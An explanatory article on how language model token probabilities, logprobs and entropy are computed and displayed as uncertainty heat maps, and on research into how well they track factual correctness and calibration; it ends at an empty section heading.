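# Token probability displays as a signal of uncertainty in language model output, and how users interpret them

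## What is a token probability, and what does a display of it show?

A token probability is a number between 0 and 1 that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, assigns to each token, or piece of text, it might write next. Some programming interfaces return these numbers along with the text, and since about 2019 researchers and developers have built displays that colour each word of an answer by its probability. These displays are appealing because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and the colours seem to show where the model was unsure. But the probability describes the model's choice of words, and readers mostly want to know whether a statement is true. How well the probability indicates truth and how people respond to the colours are empirical questions.

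### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark; a common word usually makes one token, while a rare name may split into several. At each step the model takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. These scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

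pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Token probabilities are therefore shares of a fixed total, and even a model with no information about a question must distribute 100% over its tokens. The formula has no separate term for ignorance, though some of the probability may go to tokens that begin a sentence such as "I don't know".

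Software then picks one token, adds it to the prefix and starts the next step. It can always take the most probable token, but more often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before applying softmax, the software divides every score by a setting called temperature. A value below 1 concentrates probability on the top candidates, and a value above 1 spreads it more evenly. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the third falls to about half a percent, and at 2 it rises to 14%. Google's *Content generation parameters* points out that, because the draw is random, the chosen token may not be the most probable one. A low-probability word on the screen may therefore be the third most probable candidate, selected by chance.

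The probability shown in a display does not always include the temperature adjustment. *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, a tutorial for the Python library ELI5, sets the temperature to 0 when it queries OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that setting, the adjusted distribution would put all the probability on a single token, and every word would look certain. The tutorial's display still has graded colours, so its probabilities must come from before the adjustment.

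Interfaces usually return the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log probability or logprob. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, −0.69 means about 50%, and −2.30 means about 10%. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini has to classify the restaurant review "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample output, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which convert to 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

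### One sentence worked through

Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and a model answers "It opened in 1932." The numbers in the table are invented, and for simplicity each step has only three candidate tokens. A real model would also spread a little probability over thousands of others.

| Token written | Probability | Logprob | Other candidates | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
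| It | 0.60 | −0.51 | The 0.35, Sydney 0.05 | 1.19 |
| opened | 0.80 | −0.22 | was 0.15, officially 0.05 | 0.88 |
| in | 0.50 | −0.69 | on 0.45, to 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 1932 | 0.90 | −0.11 | March 0.06, 1931 0.04 | 0.57 |
| . | 0.70 | −0.36 | comma 0.20, after 0.10 | 1.16 |

Each probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole sentence is their product: 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.15. The logprobs add up to −1.89, and exp(−1.89) is also about 0.15. This 15% is the chance that the model would produce exactly these five tokens, not the chance that the bridge opened in 1932. The model could also have begun with "The bridge", or continued with "on 19 March 1932", and still given the same correct year. The least probable token in the answer is "in".

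The product of the token probabilities also shrinks as a text gets longer, whatever the text says, so tools that give a whole answer one score tend to use an average. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation framework for people who audit AI systems, uses the mean logprob, which is −0.38 here. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean logprob with its sign reversed, or about 1.46. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token in the answer a probability of 1.

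The last column of the table holds the entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0 bits; two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and four give 2. Unlike the probability of the chosen token, entropy reflects how the remaining probability is spread. If the chosen token has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit when one other token has the other 50%, but about 3.8 bits when fifty other tokens have 1% each. Displays often have to estimate entropy from an incomplete list of tokens. Google's interface, in the version Dong describes, returned at most 20 alternatives per token, and summing over a truncated list underestimates the entropy somewhat.

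Whether any of these figures should be called "confidence" depends on calibration. Probabilities are well calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right. For a language model, "right" could mean that the token the model favoured is the next one in an existing text, or that the resulting statement is true. A model could be well calibrated in the first sense and badly calibrated in the second, and only measurement can show how closely the two are related in a given model.

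UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Visualizing LLMs response uncertainty* (2024), a demonstration for medical staff at the University of California, San Francisco, shows GPT-4's token probabilities for two prompts. GPT-4 completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.99995. Asked to complete "The best food is" with one word, it answered "pizza" at 0.734. Formally, both figures measure how strongly the model favours one word over the alternatives. The first also looks like knowledge of a fact, but the second can't be, because there is no fact about which food is best.

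### What a reader sees

The most common display is a heat map, which colours the background or the letters of each word according to its probability. The colours have no agreed meaning. Dark red marks high probability in the UCSF notebook and low probability in several other tools. Some displays mark only the improbable words, a practice usually called uncertainty highlighting. Readers usually have to take an extra step to see exact values. In ELI5, for example, they appear when the reader moves the pointer over a token. Other tools open a list of the most probable alternatives. This is probably the most informative form, because it shows the reader whether the alternatives are, for example, two synonyms or two different dates.

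GLTR, an early and influential tool released by Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush in 2019, was designed to help people recognise machine-written text. It ran a passage through a language model and coloured each word by its rank among the model's predictions, with green for the top ten, then yellow, red and purple for rarer choices. Human prose tends to contain more red and purple, since people pick unlikely words more often than the models of that time did. An improbable word in GLTR was therefore evidence of a human author, not a sign that the text might be false. OpenAI's playground, a web page where developers could test prompts on GPT-3 from 2020 onwards, applied the same idea to the model's own output. It had an option to colour the generated tokens by probability and list the alternatives for each.

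Berry (2026) presents *LLMbench* as a workbench for close reading in the digital humanities that shows two models' answers to one prompt side by side. It leaves words with a probability above roughly 70% uncoloured and shades the others from pale yellow to deep red. Clicking a word shows the alternatives and the entropy at that position. In Berry's example, a question about an essay by Italo Calvino, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote its 26th token with a probability of 11.76% and an entropy of 2.315 bits, while GPT-4o wrote its 26th with 49.27% and 1.567 bits. The tool can also plot entropy as a curve along the text, compress an answer into a grid of coloured cells, or draw it as a three-dimensional landscape whose peaks are the high-entropy positions. The two answers totalled somewhat under 700 tokens, of which 174 were below the 70% line, so about a quarter of this ordinary, fluent prose was coloured.

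Berry's purpose is to let readers see that a generated text could have come out differently, and token probabilities do support that reading. Lucas and colleagues treat low probabilities as a sign of elevated risk of hallucination, a fluent but false statement. The two tools show much the same data, but the second reading also assumes a link between how probable the wording is and whether the statement is true.

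### Which providers return the numbers

A display needs a model whose token probabilities are available, and these have become harder to get from the leading commercial models. At OpenAI, availability depends mainly on reasoning. Recent models write out long working before they answer, and developers set how much with a "reasoning effort" parameter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* allows logprobs only when that parameter is "none", and warns that requests for them will fail on the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps this rule. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so they can return logprobs, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it and so cannot. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models adds that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none". If the same rule applies to them, and there is no sign that it doesn't, the company's strongest public model returns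 no token probabilities.

Logprobs have been unreliable even in the permitted cases. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got logprobs for the written tokens from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning off, but on GPT-5.2 and 5.4 the server returned an error when they requested two or more alternatives per token. One of them later found that the error was gone on GPT-5.4 but remained on its smaller version. According to OpenAI's retirement schedule, GPT-4o, the model in both the ELI5 and the LLMbench examples, will shut down on January 14, 2027.

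Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, announcing them in Dong's post, but has since withdrawn them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug, and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time, but according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notices, requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3 models since December 1, 2026. The smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite remains in service. For Gemini 4 the evidence is indirect. Google's migration guide does not mention logprobs, but it tells developers to remove temperature and the other sampling settings from their requests, which gives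 little reason to expect that access to the probabilities will return.

LLMbench can query Anthropic's models, but Berry does not list Anthropic among the providers that return logprobs. The list does include some openly downloadable models, available through the hosting services Fireworks and Together. Anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can also compute the full distribution, without the limit of 20 alternatives, although few ready-made server programs return these numbers, according to ELI5.

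Even if OpenAI's reasoning models returned logprobs for their final answers, those logprobs would be conditional on reasoning tokens that OpenAI does not reveal through its interface. The ELI5 tutorial shows how earlier text can affect the probabilities in an answer. It gives GPT-4o a table lamp description that contains no price and asks for one anyway, and the price comes back with visibly lower probability than the material. When the prompt asks for an analysis of the likely price first, the model settles on $225 during the analysis and then repeats that figure in its final answer with very high probability. The guess is no better founded than before, but the uncertainty now appears in the earlier sentences, where the model first committed to a number, so a display of the final answer alone would miss it.

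No mass-market chatbot is known to show token probabilities to its users. In May 2026, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they knew of no standard web interface that presents these probabilities in a form accessible to non-technical people, and they gave this as a reason for building their own. The people who have used such displays are mostly developers, researchers and participants in experiments, and the participants usually saw the colours for the first time during the study.

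## What can make a token improbable besides a doubtful fact?

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so a token can be improbable simply because other good tokens compete with it. The table gives four invented cases. Each has three candidates with the same probabilities, and for simplicity each candidate counts as a single token.

| Cause | Question | 40% | 35% | 25% | Probability on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
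| Several wordings | Which country in North America has the most people? | United States | USA | America | 100% |
| Several good answers | Can you name an animal that lives in the desert? | camel | scorpion | meerkat | 100% |
| Ambiguous question | When did the series *The Office* end? | 2013 | 2003 | 2002 | 100%, but under different readings |
| Missing knowledge | In what year did a certain minor poet die? | 1871 | 1874 | 1869 | 40% at most |

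In every row, the top candidate has a probability of 40% and the entropy is 1.56 bits. If the model wrote the top candidate each time, a display would colour the four answers identically, although only the poet's date is a doubtful fact. All three dates for *The Office* are correct under some reading of the question, because the American series ended in 2013, while the British one had its last regular episode in 2002 and its last special in 2003.

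### Competing wordings and competing answers

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced that term for competition between wordings. The paper studied multiple-choice tests in which the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. One question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is not an option. An unsuitable option such as "puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

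Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.2% after the question and 0.001% after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has 0.4% and 0.02%. The ratios are 200 and 20, so the rarer phrase now ranks first. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier half of another science test, ARC, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, so the division apparently also removes some useful information.

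*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the size of the competition. For each option, it subtracts the option's own probability from the total probability of all strings with the same meaning, then adds up the differences. If the listed options were "United States" and "Canada", the first row of the table would give 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The paper also notes that competition cannot change the model's choice as long as the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. That reassures someone scoring a test, but a display shows the 40% itself, so the word looks doubtful to the reader whether or not the ranking is right. One way to address this problem is semantic entropy, a measure that groups answers by meaning before computing their spread.

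A token can also be improbable because the question has several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model divides its probability evenly among N equally good answers, each gets 1/N, and the negative logprob, a common uncertainty score, is ln N. With four good answers, each gets 25% and a score of 1.39. With twenty, each gets 5% and a score of 3.00, although the model can give more correct answers. Real distributions roughly follow this pattern. In an example from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), a Mistral model was asked which countries have a Mediterranean coast, and its probability was spread over Italy, Spain, Greece and others. Across many such questions, the probability of the top answer fell as the number of valid answers grew, while their combined probability stayed about the same.

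In longer texts the model also has a choice of what to mention next. Suppose the candidates to follow "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in" are "Physics" at 40%, "Chemistry" at 25%, "1903" at 20% and "1911" at 15%. All four lead to true statements, yet the entropy is 1.9 bits. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which claim to make, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. It argues that only uncertainty about the fact matters for fact-checking, but a single token distribution mixes all three. In program code, a variable name can likewise have a low probability without being wrong, because the programmer could have chosen a different name.

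Words that carry information also tend to have low probabilities. In *SH2*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran LLaMA2-7B over 1,000 news articles and picked out the words that were hardest to predict. Nouns, proper names and adjectives were overrepresented among them, while conjunctions, determiners and prepositions were not. Journalists had written these articles, so low probabilities mostly marked words that a reader could not have guessed from the preceding text, rather than errors. A display of generated text will probably colour many names and descriptive words for the same reason, whether or not the model has them right.

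### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty from ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it lies in the question or the data, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin: no further information would allow a better prediction than 50% heads. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody has looked. The best prediction is still 50%, but one glance would settle the matter, so this uncertainty is epistemic. The usual way to separate the two is

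H(y) = I(y; φ) + E[H(y | φ)]

where y is the outcome and φ stands for whatever the predictor could still find out. The last term is the entropy that would remain, on average, if φ were known, and this is the aleatoric part. I(y; φ), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing φ would reduce the entropy, and this is the epistemic part. Both coins have a total entropy of 1 bit. For the fair coin all of it is aleatoric, and for the coin with identical sides all of it is epistemic. A token distribution gives only the total.

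*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a clear example of missing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. (The model wrote the dates as numbers, and "03-07" could also mean 7 March.) More information would have removed the uncertainty. A question about *The Office* needs clarification instead, because a model that knows all three of the show's dates still has to find out which series the user means. The statistical terms do not fit language perfectly, though. Goloburda and colleagues point out that a user can clear up an ambiguous question, so its uncertainty is not irreducible, and that a variety of good answers is not noise. They therefore treat ambiguity, variety and missing knowledge as three separate sources of uncertainty.

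To see how each source affects the usual scores, they built 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has a question with one right answer, a question that accepts any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a question that lacks an essential detail. Five models answered the questions, and 16 uncertainty measures, some of them based on token probabilities, scored the answers. Where several answers were valid, correct answers received higher uncertainty scores and looked more like errors. When a detail was missing, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one reading, and their answers received lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions. The even spread in the *Office* row of the table is therefore a favourable case. A model may well give 2013 a probability of 95%, and a display would then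 give the reader no hint that the question had another meaning.

Several recent methods try to separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by the model's ignorance. A common approach has a model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one, and measure ambiguity by how much the answers disagree. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object that the model's ignorance also affects this measure. A model that knows only when the American version of *The Office* ended may answer "2013" for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. A model that doesn't know the answer to a clear question may also answer two paraphrases of it differently, which makes the question look ambiguous.

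Their alternative uses clarifications of the question instead of answers. A model lists possible clarifications, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. If two of four clarifications concern the American series, one concerns the last regular British episode and one concerns the last special, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. On three sets of ambiguous and clear questions, this method scored 63.34, against 60.85 for methods that use answers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The gain in efficiency was much larger, with between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens. The method still misses any reading that the model doesn't propose.

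Other work concerns in-context learning, in which the model has to infer the task from a few solved examples in the prompt. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) add probe questions to the prompt and use them to compute an upper limit for aleatoric uncertainty, which gives a lower limit for epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity instead.

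The POSTECH method first finds the 20 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that contribute most to the task. It adds up their activity on the current prompt into a "self-function vector", which should summarise what the model has inferred about the task. It then adds this vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through the layers. The method treats the entropy of the resulting prediction as the aleatoric part, and the ordinary entropy minus this figure as the epistemic part.

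Chung and colleagues tested the aleatoric score on prompts designed to raise one kind of uncertainty without the other. They mislabeled a growing share of the solved examples, which makes the data contradictory and should raise the score. They also reworded the question and inserted odd characters, which should make it unfamiliar to the model without changing the score. On vocabulary questions with LLaMA2-70B, the score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrong labels, compared with 0.73 for ordinary entropy. Its correlation with the distortion of the question was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for entropy.

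The improvements are modest, and smaller models did not always show them. On LLaMA2-7B, ordinary entropy tracked the wrong labels better in three of five datasets. On Qwen2.5-7B, the aleatoric score rose with the distortion almost as much as ordinary entropy did (0.289 against 0.295). Kyunghyang Shinmun reported the team's view that performance was consistent from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The method also requires tuning for each model and access to the model's internal activity, so a developer who receives only logprobs from a commercial provider could not use it.

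### Near-certain tokens in a false statement

Competing words, competing answers and some ambiguous questions make sound statements look doubtful. False statements can also look certain, because every token probability is conditional on the prefix. Suppose a model has to name the chief engineer of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, John Bradfield, and writes "John Shuttleworth" instead. The surname might take three tokens:

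| Token | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| Shutt | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| lew | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| orth | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The 0.99 for "lew" is the probability that these letters follow "Shutt". It would be just as high in a sentence about a real Mr Shuttleworth. A display that marks tokens below 70% would colour the first five letters of the false name and leave the other seven plain. Averaging makes the false name even harder to spot. The average logprob of the surname's tokens corresponds to a probability of 37%, but if the sentence has 17 other tokens at 95% each, the same average over the whole sentence corresponds to 82%. If the next sentence mentions Shuttleworth again, even "Shutt" may be close to 100%, because the name is now in the prefix.

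Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, found this pattern in a real answer. Google's Gemma 7B had to name the language with the most speakers that is not an official language of the United States, and wrongly began with "Spanish". Every later token had a high probability, so scores based on the whole answer showed little uncertainty. Their proposed correction starts from the rule of total probability, where Tᵢ means that token i is true:

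P(Tᵢ) = P(Tᵢ | Tᵢ₋₁) P(Tᵢ₋₁) + P(Tᵢ | not Tᵢ₋₁) (1 − P(Tᵢ₋₁))

In the surname, "lew" can be right only if "Shutt" is right, so the second term is zero and the result is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%. The same step gives about 5% for "orth", so the whole name now looks doubtful. This calculation treats 0.05 as the chance that "Shutt" is right, but strictly speaking, a token probability is not the chance that a token is right. In ordinary text the second term is also unknown, and Vazhentsev and colleagues train a small additional model to estimate it.

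Across many errors, the signal is strongest at the first token of the unsupported passage. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used answers from three Llama 2 models and one Mistral model in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Entropy distinguished the first token of these passages from supported text fairly well, with a score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. For later tokens, the score was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so most tokens in a typical unsupported passage looked ordinary. Even at the first token, the signal varied considerably between answers.

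An early error can also produce new ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of working, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models answered "Yes" or "No" before showing any working more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime, then justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it recognised that 13 is not a factor. When shown their own false justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. The experiment did not measure token probabilities, but it shows how strongly a wrong prefix can shape what follows. Asking the models to reason step by step greatly reduced wrong answers. When an answer was still wrong, an earlier error in the reasoning had usually led to further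 false claims.

### Forking tokens

If early tokens constrain later ones so strongly, some positions should matter more than others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, they went through each GPT-3.5 answer position by position. For every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, they had the model complete the text 30 times and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per answer, so they analysed only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

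In one case GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Early in its reasoning, most completions ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney, or were divided among others. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", after which nearly all completions ended with that wrong name. Confidence estimated from the first token would have been about 40%, and from the last token about 100%. The same effect appears in ELI5's table lamp example, where the guessed price became near certain once the model had written it down. Other forks were less obvious, as in a maths problem about electricity use where the final answer depended on whether an opening bracket or the word "by" came next.

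Token probability alone does not show whether the choice of token affects the final answer. Suppose "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%, and 90% of completions reach the same final answer after either word. The entropy is 1 bit, but the choice has no effect on the answer. Now suppose a bracket has a probability of 80% and "by" has 20%, and that 90% of completions reach answer A after the bracket but only 10% do after "by". The entropy is only 0.72 bits, so a heat map would mark this position less strongly than the first, although this choice largely determines the answer.

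Resampling also introduces error. If half of all possible completions lead to a given answer, a sample of 30 will typically miss that share by about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 by 1.6. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 200 completions per alternative for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for a few of them. In these larger samples, the distribution of final answers changed smoothly or hardly at all along most of the text, with abrupt changes at only a few forks. Most of the smaller jumps in sparser data were sampling noise. Some of the minor fluctuations in the 2024 curves may also be noise, but the collapse at "Mia" is too large to be explained that way. The 2026 experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters and fairly short answers, so it remains open whether large reasoning models also have so few forks.

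In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term "forking tokens" more loosely. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens of its reasoning. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672, which is just under one bit if the logarithm is natural. The words with the highest average entropy were connectors such as "however", "since" and "thus", along with "wait" and "suppose". Word endings, like the final pieces of "Shuttleworth", and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest.

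Wang and colleagues classify the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy as forks, without resampling each one to see whether the answer changes. This gives far more forks than the few per answer in *Forking Fast*. They do have evidence that these tokens matter as a group. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt the model's results much more than lowering it elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems with checkable answers, updates based only on the top 20% of tokens worked about as well as updates based on all of them for an 8-billion-parameter model. For a 32-billion-parameter model they worked better, by 11 points on the 2025 competition.

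A highlighted "however" in a piece of reasoning thus marks a place where the argument could have taken another direction. The word makes no factual claim, and the new direction may be better or worse. The fork at "Mia" led away from the right answer, but another fork could lead a model out of a mistake. Resampling measures how consistently the model reaches the same answer from each point, but not whether that answer is correct. If a model has learned a common misconception, all 1,000 completions may end in the same wrong answer, and the text will then contain no forking tokens.

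## How well do token probabilities predict whether an answer is true?

To test how well a score predicts whether an answer is true, researchers give a model many questions with known answers and compare the score for each of its answers with whether that answer was right. The score can be a token probability or any other number between 0 and 1. Scores are well calibrated if they match the share of right answers, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. They discriminate well if right answers score higher than wrong ones. Scores can have either property without the other, so studies measure them separately.

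### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by score, often ten bins that are each 10 percentage points wide. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give the formula as

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the number of answers in total, acc(Bₘ) is the share of right answers in the bin, and conf(Bₘ) is their average score. The ECE is therefore the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bins. If a model gives every answer 90% and only 60% are right, the ECE is 0.30.

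The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Here are ten invented answers with their scores:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
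|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

All ten answers fall into the top bin. Their average score is 0.945 but only half are right, so the ECE is 0.445, which is very poor. The ranking is still excellent, with an AUROC of 0.96, because the right answer has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A display that colours words below 70% would leave all ten answers plain, while a threshold of 93.5% would mark four of the five wrong answers and none of the right ones. If every answer scored 0.5 instead, the ECE would be 0 because half the answers are right, but the scores would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

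Some studies compute ECE using only the option the model chose in a multiple-choice question, and others use every option. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, always gives its chosen option 99%, and is right 75% of the time. The ECE is 0.24 for the chosen options alone but 0.12 for all four, because the gap for the rejected options is only 8 percentage points. ECE figures are therefore easier to compare within a study than between studies.

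### Early results on multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test with lettered options, the whole answer can be a single token, such as B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this format to test Anthropic's base models, which had been through only the initial next-token training. The largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave the letters probabilities that closely matched how often those letters were correct, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The match was much worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above", an answer the models chose too rarely.

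The models had to see the options before answering. Otherwise they would have split the answer's probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and no single token would have carried it. Free text always has this problem, so good calibration on lettered options doesn't show that the probabilities behind the coloured words in an ordinary answer are well calibrated.

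Even in multiple choice, the probability recorded in a study may differ from the one a display would show, because researchers often divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If a base model gives A 18% and the other three letters 2% each, the study records 75% for A, while a display of the raw probabilities would show 18%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that, with its main prompt, the four letters together received an average of 24% of the probability from base models and 99% from post-trained models.

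Post-training damaged the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues had found. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints two charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage in their own post-trained model, and largely repaired it by computing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5. With two options, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it can improve calibration without affecting AUROC.

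*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) shows how much post-trained models can differ. On practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that this verbalised confidence was usually better calibrated than the conditional probabilities of post-trained models. However, they estimated those probabilities by drawing ten answers to each question and counting how often each answer came up, rather than by using logprobs, so the result does not directly concern the numbers in a token probability display.

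Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) covers 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen option predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the other four. In more capable models, the probabilities were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but they were no better calibrated. The paper concludes that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it.

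### Calibration over meanings

For free text, the probability of one wording matters less than the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated this total by drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping those that meant the same. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, in any wording, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Even those with under a billion parameters did well, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on lettered multiple-choice questions improved with model size.

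This is surprising because nothing in the initial training refers to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answers to certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on the choice between that answer and all others is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training should already have made this correction in a well-trained base model.

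To lower its confidence in the answer "Paris", a model has to lower the combined probability of "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other wording, starting with the first token. This is feasible only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on arithmetic word problems by training small add-ons to predict those probabilities from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict in this way were also better calibrated.

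The theory does not extend to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that draws them in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours raising the first answer's probability towards 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were reasonably well calibrated, but one further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much less well calibrated.

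Reasoning also upset calibration, unexpectedly by making base models' confidence too low. When they worked through arithmetic problems step by step, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

A display cannot show this kind of confidence because it has the token probabilities of only one answer, and those probabilities also depend on the wording.

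### Why calibrated models still state falsehoods

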